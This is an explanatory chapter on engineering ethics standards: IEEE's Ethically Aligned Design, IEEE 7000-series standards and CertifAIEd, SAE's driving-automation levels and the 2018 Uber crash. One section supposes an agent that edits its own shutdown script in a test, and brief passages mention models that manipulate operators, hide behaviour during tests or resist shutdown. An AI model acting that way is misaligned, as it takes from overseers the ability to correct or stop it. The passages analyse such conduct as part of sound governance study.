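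The committee supported its advice to start early with an example from software. The designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. This saved memory and made code more elegant, but it left C programs open to buffer overflows, in which data spills past the space reserved for it. Attackers still exploited this weakness decades later. The committee wrote that the designers might have avoided it if they had been thinking about security.

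The story supports the claim that early choices are hard to reverse. It is less useful for deciding which choices to make, because the danger in C's design is obvious mainly in hindsight. The committee advised teams to pick a development method that leads to systems "that can be easily aligned", but it did not name such a method or explain how to recognise one.

Ethically Aligned Design considers a system "safe by design" if extra precautions turn out to be unnecessary when everything goes according to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is therefore not safe by design, even if restrictions on its actions prevent it from doing so. Boxes, tripwires and monitors are still worth having as fail-safes, but they should not be the first line of defence.

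Safety engineers in other fields generally have the same priorities, preferring to remove a hazard rather than guard against it. A chemical plant that stores less of a toxic gas is safer than one with a large tank and a good alarm. But a plant manager knows how to store less gas, whereas nobody has an established way to train a highly capable model and guarantee that it has no harmful incentives. A developer who can't meet the definition has to rely on the fail-safes or not build the system, and the committee did not discuss how to choose between these options.

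### Review boards and the common good principle

The rest of the chapter dealt with the people and institutions around the technology. The committee noted that researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work and may face unfamiliar moral problems, including whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration. It recommended that organisations set up review boards for projects that aim to build very capable and autonomous systems, and cited Google DeepMind and Lucid AI as companies that had already done so.

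The committee recommended that the boards consist of impartial experts from different fields and follow a project from its beginning. Teams should also decide in advance which events trigger a special review. The committee suggested three: a system performs far better than expected, improves itself rapidly, or fails to accept correction. Fixing the triggers early is sensible because a team that has just had a spectacular success may be reluctant to stop and examine it. But the committee asked the boards only to "support and oversee" researchers. It did not propose letting a board halt a project, and it did not explain how members would stay impartial if the company under review appointed them.

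The committee also recommended designs that lead to good outcomes regardless of the "moral fortitude" of the research team, because a single team that deploys a very powerful system might face enormous temptation. This recommendation is in some tension with codes of ethics, which depend on the integrity of the engineers who follow them. The two can still work together, since it takes conscientious engineers to choose such a design.

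The committee wanted researchers to share safety problems and methods freely across companies and countries, but to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks for other results. It also asked institutions to encourage researchers to tell the wider research community, without fear of retribution, if their own lab falls short of the best safety practice. This disclosure is broader than what ACM's code later allowed for confidential evidence.

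At the end of the chapter, the committee encouraged developers to adopt Bostrom's common good principle as a norm. Under this principle, anyone who builds a superintelligence should do so "only for the benefit of all humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. That rules out building one to give a single company or country control over the rest. The principle does not specify who decides what benefits humanity, and almost any developer could claim to be following it.

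### An agent that edits its shutdown script

Suppose a lab is training a software agent and expects it to manage coding tasks that take a person about an hour. Halfway through training, the agent completes tasks that would take a person a week. In a sealed test environment, it also edits the script that was about to shut it down.

If the lab had followed the 2016 draft, both events would be on its list of triggers and the review board would step in. The team could not defend the system by pointing out that the sealed environment had held, because the edit suggests that the system has some tendency to avoid shutdown, and a system with that tendency is not safe by design under the committee's definition. The board would have to ask whether the training method had produced the behaviour. If it had, the lab would face the late change of method that the committee had warned about.

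The chapter would not help the board decide what to do next, because it sets no capability level at which training should stop and no standard of evidence for deciding that the lab has fixed the problem. A patch might remove the behaviour or only train the system not to show it during tests.

The eight 2019 principles would also give the board some grounds for action. The accountability principle would entitle it to a clear rationale for the edit, and the principle on misuse requires creators to guard against "all potential misuses and risks". But none of the eight distinguishes resistance to shutdown from other kinds of failure, so a team could treat it as an ordinary software bug.

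### Reception among alignment readers

People who followed alignment research had mixed reactions to the 2016 draft. In an online discussion soon after its release, one reader was surprised and pleased that a major engineering body had cited Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and had thanked MIRI for its work. Another saw the document as a list of things for conscientious developers to think about, with no guidance on building a safe superintelligence. The harshest commenter dismissed it as a collection of buzzwords driven by a desire to regulate. A researcher who had attended a workshop on the chapter replied, in effect, that the section was good because people from the field had taken part, and would otherwise have been terrible.

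A handful of comments cannot represent a whole field, but the researcher's explanation fits the list of authors. Because the committee was open, six people could put alignment research into an IEEE document by volunteering to write it. A later committee with different volunteers could just as easily leave it out.

### From the 2017 draft to the missing chapter

In the second draft, IEEE changed the section's title to "Safety and Beneficence of *Alleged*" AGI and superintelligence. It also summarised the section more guardedly, noting that powerful technologies in general carry considerable risk from misuse or poor design. IEEE added the words "according to some theories" to the claim that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous and harder to correct as systems approach AGI. It still kept a strong technical warning that people probably cannot align every AGI-level design with human interests,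 and said developers should therefore work out how different designs will behave as they become more capable.

The First Edition has no chapter on the subject. IEEE explained in the acknowledgements that "for timing reasons" it had been unable to include three chapters, on AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (such as virtual reality). The chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had completed review and IEEE had accepted them. It is unclear whether a finished version of the superintelligence chapter ever came out.

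Timing is the only reason IEEE has documented. It is plausible because the initiative had planned to put every candidate recommendation to a vote before the final version, and IEEE's note implies that the three chapters were still under review. Bourgon and Mallah also remained chairs of their committee, and IEEE thanked them for their leadership.

The word "alleged" shows that some people in the initiative doubted the vocabulary, but it does not show that anyone removed the chapter for that reason. The initiative was wary of grand terms in general. Its 2017 summary also used the phrase "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" about machines and advised against the term artificial intelligence itself. A remark by Konstantinos Karachalios, head of the IEEE Standards Association, when the second draft came out could suggest that IEEE found the subject embarrassing. He said in Inverse's *IEEE's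 A.I. Guidelines Will Usher in a World of Ethical Robots* that consensus on human values would help to "overcome current sensationalism and fears", but he did not mention superintelligence in that remark.

The three chapters that IEEE left out of the First Edition all covered subjects that the 2017 summary had grouped as "future technology concerns". The fourth subject in that group, affective computing, which deals with machines and emotion, kept its chapter. Committees may have needed longer to agree on less settled or more political subjects. This is a guess, though it is consistent with IEEE's explanation.

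The missing weapons chapter, which appeared in the 2016 draft, also criticized the societies themselves. Its committee argued that professional codes often have significant loopholes because they hold members to certain values but don't hold the systems those members build to the same values. The committee wanted codes to address work intended to cause harm. ACM's 2018 code did so, but set no limits on the weapons themselves.

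IEEE's draft discussed catastrophic failure in detail but imposed no obligations, and IEEE stated that the second version was not a position or policy statement of the society. ACM's code does not mention superintelligence, but the association's council adopted it, and its rule on systems with unpredictable risks applies to every member. An engineer who wanted to refuse to help release a dangerous system could cite the ACM code with more authority, though the IEEE draft would be more useful for explaining what the danger might be.

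### Global Initiative 2.0

Generative AI led IEEE to return to the subject, and in 2023 the initiative's executive committee agreed on a new phase called Global Initiative 2.0. The initiative plans a report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", arguing that AI governance should move from reducing risks to building in a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design" from the start, including in generative models. It also plans to explore a family of standards for generative AI and large language models, write toolkits for industry and government, and set up a community of "AI Safety Champions".

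IEEE does not define the Safety First Principle in its description of the programme, and the contrast with managing risk is less clear than it sounds. To build safety into a model from the beginning, a developer still has to assess the risks. The difference may be in the burden of proof. Under a risk-based approach, a regulator might allow a product until someone identifies a serious danger, whereas safety first could require the developer to show that the product is safe before release. That would be a substantial change for general-purpose models, but IEEE does not say in its published plans that it intends this.

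In a longer description of the programme, IEEE adds that safety is well established in reliability engineering but that people often misunderstand it when they apply it to systems in which technology and society interact. The warning is fair, since a chatbot can run without a fault and still mislead its users. Disinformation and its effects on politics and trust are the only specific harms that IEEE singles out for urgent attention. The stated focus areas do not mention AGI, corrigibility or loss of control, so the new programme shares the phrase "safety by design" with the 2016 chapter but does not address the problem for which that committee defined it.

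### Safer Agentic AI

Some of the missing chapter's themes have returned in the work of a group on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals and act with little supervision. Hessami and Watson (2024) circulated an early outline, *Safer Agentic AI Foundations*, for informal peer review in May 2024. Ali Hessami is a systems engineer who specialises in risk and safety. Nell Watson, a technology ethicist, had served on the initiative's committee on embedding values in 2016.

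Watson and Hessami later turned the framework into a book for policymakers, developers and managers. *Safer Agentic AI* describes seven "inhibitors", which push systems towards unsafe behaviour, and nine "drivers", which keep them aligned and safe. The framework's nine areas of focus include goal alignment, value alignment, security and "goal termination", which covers how a system finishes a task and how its operators retire it. Goal termination overlaps with corrigibility, but a protocol for ending a task sets out what should happen, for operators and developers to follow, while corrigibility concerns whether a capable system will go along with it.

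The group has close ties to IEEE, but they are easy to overstate. Its website lists Watson as chair of "IEEE's Agentic AI Expert Focus Group". Hessami chairs the IEEE P7000 standard on technology ethics and is vice-chair of an IEEE programme for certifying AI ethics. However, the website describes the group as a community of practice, and the 2024 outline gave the two leaders' own contact details instead of IEEE's. IEEE does not list the group among the focus areas of Global Initiative 2.0. The group released the framework through its own website and a commercial publisher, Kogan Page, and not as an IEEE standard. A company that adopts the framework is therefore following the advice of specialists with senior roles in IEEE's ethics work, and should not present it as an IEEE-approved requirement.

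## Turning values into requirements: the IEEE 7000 standards

IEEE's 7000 series of standards contains its approved requirements on the ethics of technology. The series grew out of the initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, but each standard also had to pass an IEEE ballot. The central standard, IEEE 7000-2021, is meant to provide a method for turning principles into practice, which Mittelstadt found missing in AI development.

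The idea is to treat an ethical value much as engineers treat a weight limit or a top speed. A team identifies the values that matter for a product, ranks them, writes them as requirements, and records which part of the design each requirement connects to. Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer (2024) point out in *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering* that busy engineers can easily ignore a statement of values. A requirement is harder to ignore because it goes on the same list as the rest of the work and somebody has to test it.

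Developers can also build values into a product without noticing. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) compares two voice assistants from 2017. When a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. The assistant from the Russian company Yandex answered, "No one said life is a fun event." The first reply favours compassion and the second toughness, and a child who grows up with either assistant may hear many such replies.

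Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, was vice-chair of the working group that wrote IEEE 7000, and the group started from her textbook. According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), the group had 34 members and answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. Seventy-seven people voted, and 93% approved. The group decided early on not to make the standard mainly about AI because that would have narrowed its purpose, so it applies to all kinds of products and services. ISO and IEC adopted the text in November 2022 as part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

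### A homework chatbot, step by step

An invented example shows how the five processes of IEEE 7000 fit together. A company plans a chatbot that helps pupils aged 11 to 14 with their mathematics homework, and it rents the underlying language model from an AI lab. It appoints a "Value Lead", someone who knows enough about both ethics and engineering to guide the project. The Value Lead runs the discussions, but under the standard, managers and developers should share responsibility for ethics.

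The company begins with the concept of operations, a description of who will use the system, where and for what. Its staff visit schools and learn that most pupils do their homework alone in the evening, and that teachers use the results to see who is stuck. The staff also list the outside systems the chatbot depends on, mainly the lab's model.

To elicit values, the team then puts three questions to a broad group of stakeholders, in this case pupils, parents and teachers as well as its own developers. Each question comes from a school of moral philosophy:

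- Utilitarianism: which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if many people used it?
- Virtue ethics: what would the system do in the long run to the character of the people it affects?
- Duty ethics: which of the team's own principles does the system affect that are important enough to preserve in society?

If the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

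A parent might answer the utilitarian question by saying that the chatbot would help children who have nobody at home to ask. A teacher might reply that perfect homework would hide which pupils need help. The question about character raises the worry that pupils who always get a finished answer will stop trying. Under duty ethics, a developer might insist that a machine should never let a child believe it is a person.

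These sessions produce long lists. Across three case studies, Spiekermann and Winkler found that each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up identified 54 ways its platform could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote.

The team sorts its list into "core values", which people usually want for their own sake, and "value qualities", which show what a core value means in this setting. For the chatbot, one core value could be independence in learning, and one of its value qualities could be that pupils try a problem before they see the solution. The team then draws on law and philosophy to fill gaps, since stakeholders seldom think of everything. For example, a parent who worries about recordings may not know that data protection law covers much more.

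Managers and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using seven criteria:

- Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
- The organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end.
- Its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities under their own principles.
- It respects any ethical principles that it has already published.
- It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
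- It preserves the environment as far as possible.
- It considers existing ethical guidelines.

The process deliberately introduces guidelines late. Spiekermann and Winkler describe an exercise with a tracking system for older customers in a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of common values named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, which had not read the list, talked to customers in the shop and concluded that helpfulness mattered most and that customers would give up some privacy for it. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence that ready-made lists distort people's judgement. But it could also mean that customers overlook a risk they cannot see, which is a good reason to consult laws and guidelines before finalizing the ranking.

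In the next process, the team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement". For the chatbot, one requirement might be that it lets a pupil attempt a problem before it shows the solution. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the software. For example, the company might have to train teachers to read a weekly report on where their pupils got stuck.

In risk-based design, the team identifies what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement. A pupil could pretend to be a teacher, or get the answer by breaking a problem into small questions. The lab could also update its model and change how the chatbot behaves. For each threat the team specifies a control, such as a teacher login, a separate program that compares every reply with the solution, or new tests after each update. If health, security or another critical value is at stake, the team also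 estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and documents the risk that remains.

The team can now write a requirement that a tester can check:

> In 500 scripted conversations, including 100 in which the pupil tries to trick it, the chatbot reveals the final answer before the pupil's second attempt no more than 25 times.

Transparency management, the last of the five processes, runs alongside the others. The company keeps a "Value Register", where a numbered chain links the core value to the requirement, its threats, and the controls. A school that asks why the chatbot holds back answers can follow the chain back to the teachers' original concern. If pupils find a way around the controls after launch, the company records it and repeats the analysis.

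The company chose the limit of 25. IEEE 7000 does not set a limit, or even require a number. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example about consent to data processing, information must be "comprehensible for laypeople". A tester can check that only after somebody has decided which laypeople to ask and how many of them must understand the information.

### IEEE 7000 and general-purpose models

The chatbot company would soon have trouble with the lab that supplies its model. Spiekermann and Winkler write that IEEE 7000 requires partners who will give access to their systems, and that such partners are often hard to find. The company cannot see how the lab trained the model and may not be able to stop the lab from changing it. Spiekermann and Winkler advise companies to give up some preferred suppliers or build the missing part in-house. That may work for a payment system, but few companies that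 make school software could train their own large language model.

A lab that wanted to apply IEEE 7000 to the model itself would have a different problem, because the standard starts from a specified context of use and a general-purpose model has thousands. The lab could still apply the process to one product, such as its consumer chat application, or to one default behaviour, such as how the model replies to a sad user. It could not cover everything the model can do, because stakeholders can only name harms they can imagine and the lab may discover an ability after training. The contents list of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) includes an annex on control over AI systems, but the annex is labelled informative, which means it adds no requirements.

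IEEE 7000 also gives safety a weaker position than the codes of ethics do. A paramountcy clause puts public safety first in every conflict, whereas IEEE 7000 lets each organisation rank the values itself. Several of the seven ranking criteria favour safety, but none guarantees it the top place. The criterion about the business mission could even count against a value that is expensive to protect. If a ranking put safety too low, an engineer who belongs to IEEE could still appeal to the society's code.

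### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 sets out graded levels of a single value, transparency. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the July 2021 draft, and the published standard's wording may differ in places. They define transparency as honest information from a system or its designers that is relevant to the causes of the system's actions and that the recipient can understand. An accident investigator needs to know different things from a child, so the draft has a separate scale for each of five audiences, running from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

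| Audience | Example of a lower level | Example of a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Level 1: a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Level 4: a function that answers "what would you do if...?" |
| Public and bystanders | Level 1: the system identifies itself as a machine | Level 2: people can tell where its sensors are and what data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | Level 2: a description of the system and how its maker validated it | Level 3: a simulation of the system |
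| Accident investigators | Level 1: a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | Level 4: a log of the reasons for its high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 1: certified quality management | Level 4: complete audit trails for quality, ethical risk and governance |

An assessor only has to decide whether a system has the feature a level describes. Level 1 generally covers what a well-designed system already has, while some of the higher levels depended on techniques still under research in 2021. The working group set these higher levels to push designers beyond current practice.

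To comply with IEEE 7001, a system only has to reach level 1 for one audience, so the homework chatbot could qualify just by introducing itself as a machine. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading and that a maker should report the level for every audience. A school that sees "complies with IEEE 7001" in a brochure should ask for the levels for all five audiences.

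Under the standard, the maker chooses the level, preferably guided by an ethical risk assessment. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a company designing a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals aims to meet level 3 for accident investigators. The company decides against logging the reasons for the robot's decisions because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, an agent built on a general-purpose model should have such a log because it can take a very wide range of actions.

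IEEE 7001 covers software as well as robots. *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review of AI in industry, lists recommender systems and chatbots for medical diagnosis among the systems covered by the final version. A general-purpose model could therefore be graded, and some grades would be easy to earn. For level 3, users need a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and a language model will readily produce such an answer. But the answer is another output of the model and may not describe what caused the earlier one. If it doesn't, it fails the standard's own definition of transparency, even though an assessor who only checked for the function would mark the requirement as met.

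Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that deep neural networks are hard to explain, and they cite research in which explanations made people too confident in a model. They still think it is worth grading systems that learn, because a low grade shows where they fall short. They also say that the working group did not consider artificial general intelligence but could update the standard later. For a lab, the most demanding part might be the scale for certifiers, whose higher levels may require source code and details of where the training data came from.

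### Fail-safe design and bias

IEEE 7009-2024, the *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE Standards Association, 2024), deals with what a system does when something goes wrong. IEEE describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms. IEEE approved the project in June 2017 and published the standard seven years later, in July 2024. In an introduction to the research behind the standard, Wallace explains that its developers drew partly on a now-public evidence base from published literature.

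According to a longer IEEE summary, the standard also includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The scope statement that IEEE (2024) issued with the published standard doesn't mention the scale, so a buyer should check that the standard itself includes it before asking a supplier for a "strong" rating.

The homework chatbot could fail safely by not answering and referring the pupil to a teacher when the program that checks its replies breaks down. Failing safely is harder for an agent that moves money or edits files, because stopping halfway through a task may do more damage than finishing it. A developer would have to define a safe state for each kind of task, but nobody can list every task for a general-purpose model in advance. A fail-safe also needs something to trigger it, and a model that misleads its operators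 may show no sign of failure. A model that resists shutdown raises the problem of corrigibility.

IEEE 7003-2024 distinguishes the bias that a system needs to do its job from harmful bias that adds to inequality. Some bias is necessary because a recommendation has to favour some things over others. Developers work through the distinction in a "bias profile" and return to it throughout the system's life. The homework chatbot might deliberately favour short words for younger pupils, but it should not give worse hints to pupils who write in a second language.

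Whether a bias is useful or harmful depends on the task, so the company that deploys a general-purpose model is usually in a better position to write the profile than the lab that trained it. But the company may find a bias it cannot remove, because only the lab controls the training data that caused it. A lab could help by publishing profiles for the most common uses of its model.

A newer document in the series, IEEE (2026), directly addresses general-purpose AI. It is the approved draft of a recommended practice on emulated empathy, for AI systems that act as a kind of partner to the user. It would apply to the homework chatbot if the company gave it a warm personality to keep pupils coming back. As a recommended practice, it would not impose requirements.

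### CertifAIEd and the Joint Specification

Buyers can't easily check a supplier's Value Register, so IEEE also offers certification through its CertifAIEd programme, which has one track for people and another for products. According to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*, the product track assesses whether an organisation's AI tool conforms to IEEE's framework. It uses the same four criteria as the track for people. Safety is not one of them, so a school could not tell from the mark whether the chatbot could give a pupil dangerous advice.

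A company can also have a product assessed and listed in a registry without getting the full mark. IEEE Standards Association's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* presents this as a first step towards full certification. A listing shows only that the company went through an assessment, though the same source says that it "proves company dedication to ethical AI".

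*AI Certification* (2021), an early critique, examined the programme while IEEE was still developing it under the name ECPAIS. Developers could then expect to earn a quality mark by following recommendations like a checklist, and IEEE had not decided whether an auditor would verify applications. The critique recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias. A single mark can hide a weak result in one area behind strong results in the others.

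IEEE went in that direction with the Joint Specification V1.0, which the IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced in November 2024 with the German engineering association VDE, the French research institute IRT SystemX and the organisation Positive AI. It combines CertifAIEd with a VDE specification and Positive AI's framework. An assessor grades a system, rather than passing or failing it, on six principles: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and the system's effects on society and the environment.

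The grades are based on many indicators and account for dependencies between the principles. For example, an assessor who can't see how a system reaches its results will find it hard to justify a high grade for fairness. The method draws heavily on VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), where VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The assessor starts with the observables, which are checkable facts such as how long a company keeps pupils' conversations. These facts determine the ratings of the indicators, which are then combined into a grade for each value.

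In a slide presentation, Hallensleben of VDE placed grades such as "Privacy A, Transparency D" between two other ways of standardising ethics. A standard could set explicit moral rules, such as whose life a car should put first, or it could require only a process, such as an ethics board. Grades leave the moral choice to the buyer but still describe the product. IEEE 7000 is much closer to the process approach.

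The Joint Specification has not become a formal IEEE standard. Its partners contributed it to an IEEE working group, which is turning it into a standard called P8000.1. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* reports that the group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. The draft has seven scores, because accountability is now a principle of its own. IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* lists P8000.1 as an active project, authorised on 4 June 2026, with no published standard.

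P8000.1 would let assessors choose criteria to suit regional norms, laws and cultural values. That makes the method easier to accept across borders, but it could make grades harder to compare. If assessors in two countries use different criteria for privacy, the same grade will mean different things, and a buyer would need to see the criteria as well as the score.

### Who uses the standards

Most published evidence of IEEE 7000's use comes from individual cases, several of them reported by people who helped write the standard or who sell services based on it. Svenja Schröder, head of requirements engineering at the Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut, described one case to IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, a project for Austria's largest private provider of educational services. The consultancy and the provider are developing software with a built-in AI assistant to run the provider's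 operations, and they applied IEEE 7000 in a series of workshops.

Schröder said the workshops uncovered risks and blind spots early, and built trust with the client's works council, which represents employees. The client valued the chance to discuss its concerns openly. These benefits are believable, and a project can be much easier to introduce when the works council trusts it. But the interview took place while the software was still being developed, and Schröder did not name any feature the team had changed or dropped because of the standard.

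Spiekermann and Winkler report a larger effect at Yoma, a platform run by the UN children's agency UNICEF. Its chief technology officer estimated that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would use it again. The work went less well at the telemedicine company, which had already fixed its business purpose and whose managers were reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that organisations should start in the earliest design phase, and that those with an existing product must be ready to invest heavily.

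Reluctant managers may be a common problem. *Implementing AI Ethics* (2023) cites research finding that software executives rarely take part in ethical design and leave it to individual teams. According to the introduction to IEEE 7000, the conditions that make the standard easier to apply include commitment from the top, sufficient time and money, and an open project culture, but companies that meet those conditions probably need the standard least.

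*How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025) presents interviews about how IEEE 7000 came about and how its first users adopted it. It appeared in a column that Pautasso and Zimmermann edited in the magazine IEEE Software. *Reports of Insights, Stories and Experience Reports* (ZIO, 2020) describes the column as a place for practitioners' stories, including things that did not work. Such interviews can help a company about to try the standard, but they cannot show how many companies use it or whether it improves their products.

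There are also few figures on the use of CertifAIEd. When IEEE announced the Joint Specification, it counted 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries but did not say how many products had been certified. The best-known user is the City of Vienna, whose deputy director general says in the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* that the city had its programme ethically certified. MISSION KI, a German government-backed initiative, used the Joint Specification when it developed its own quality and testing standards for AI. This shows that the specification has influenced other people who write standards, but it doesn't show that people who build products use it.

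### Does a good process lead to a good product?

A company can follow every step of IEEE 7000 and still release a harmful system. It might consult the wrong people, rank the values badly or set thresholds that are too easy to meet. IEEE acknowledges in the notices at the front of the standard that its standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety". A conformity claim could even do harm if it leads a customer to stop asking questions.

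Defenders can reply that a new kind of product may have no established good outcome to test for, so a careful process is the best a company can do. The process also leaves a record that others can criticise. If a school objects that the chatbot gives away answers, it can use the Value Register to see that the company accepted 25 failures in 500, and argue that the limit should be five. When a team sets numerical thresholds, a tester can also check the finished system against them.

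This reply works only as far as the thresholds measure the right thing. The homework chatbot could pass its test while pupils type two random guesses to unlock the solution and become no more independent than before. The company would find this out only if it looked at how pupils learn. IEEE 7000 gives the company a place to record such a discovery and a procedure for acting on it, but still depends on the company to investigate.

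The measured benefits so far concern the design stage. Spiekermann and Winkler say that the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development does. This is an advantage, since a team can't prevent a harm it never thought of. But the figure counts harms identified during analysis, and a longer list does not by itself make a product safer. A stronger test would compare similar products, some developed with IEEE 7000 and some without, after a year or two of use. None of the cases from Yoma, msg Plaut or the telemedicine company includes such a comparison. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), which set out the method shortly before IEEE approved the standard, left it to history to show "whether the ideas bear value".

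## SAE's levels of driving automation

SAE's levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5. They come from SAE J3016, which gives engineers, lawyers and regulators a common vocabulary for what an automated car does and what the people in it still have to do. The maker declares the level, much as the maker of a system under IEEE 7001 chooses the level of transparency it aims for, but SAE's levels are far better known.

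SAE took most of the scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which published its own levels in 2013. SAE added a level for full automation, along with more definitions and examples. It has published five editions:

- 16 January 2014: SAE International (2014) issued J3016 as an information report, with complete definitions for only the three highest levels.
- 30 September 2016: SAE International (2016) kept the names and numbers but clarified the differences between the lower levels. J3016 was now a recommended practice.
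- 15 June 2018: SAE International (2018) published a third edition.
- 30 April 2021: SAE revised the text jointly with ISO, which publishes a technically equivalent version.
- September 2026: the current edition describes each level in plainer language.

### The driving task, operating conditions and fallback

The *dynamic driving task* is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides it into six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn or gestures so that others notice the vehicle. Choosing a destination is not part of the task, so a navigation app does not count as driving automation.

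The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the maker has designed a feature to work. It can cover places, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a feature that works only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves its ODD. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise the person or the system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, for example on the hard shoulder.

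The 2021 edition uses these terms to define the levels:

| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
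| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may steer and brake for an hour, but the driver must supervise it the whole time. At Level 3 the person can stop watching the road but must respond to a request to intervene, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, because the system can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A Level 3 feature that can pull over on some roads but not others is still Level 3, and SAE does not allow fractional levels such as 2.5.

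A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. On one trip, a commuter might drive to the freeway at Level 0, switch on a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam, then get out at the office and let a Level 4 feature park the car. Automatic emergency braking has no level of its own because it only intervenes for a moment.

A Level 5 car must be able to drive on all the roads and in all the weather that a typically skilled human driver could manage. It may stop and wait in conditions that such a driver couldn't manage, such as a white-out snowstorm.

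The level alone is a poor guide to how difficult the driving is. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks with no other traffic. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs much better technology. SAE therefore considers a description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurate only if it includes both the level and the ODD, but much public discussion mentions only the level.

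### What the levels leave out

SAE designed the levels to be descriptive. J3016 sets no maximum crash rate, prescribes no tests and does not require a maker to prove that a feature works. It also does not rank higher levels as better than lower ones. SAE International's current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), states that it "is not a safety standard".

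The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a level, partly because the level depends on the role the manufacturer intends for the user. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A Level 5 car that meets a road it can't handle remains Level 5, and a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still officially has the role of being ready to take over.

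This approach lets two companies agree on who should be watching the road without first agreeing on how safe the car has to be. It also tells engineers who has which job, which they need to know before they can work out what happens if somebody fails to do it. But a numbered scale makes it easy to read a higher number as a better or safer product, and a disclaimer in a technical document of about fifty pages is unlikely to prevent that. Evidence of safety has to come from elsewhere, such as an assessment under UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products.

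### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

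The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane when she was walking across the road.

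Uber had also limited what the system could do in an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as possible to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking for times when Uber's system was driving.

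The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

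The investigators called the technology a "developmental automated driving system". SAE uses "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. Uber had designed the system to drive without help, but only on routes Uber had mapped in advance, which suggests that Uber was aiming for Level 4. Under SAE's 2021 edition, a Level 4 design does not become Level 2 when a test driver supervises it.

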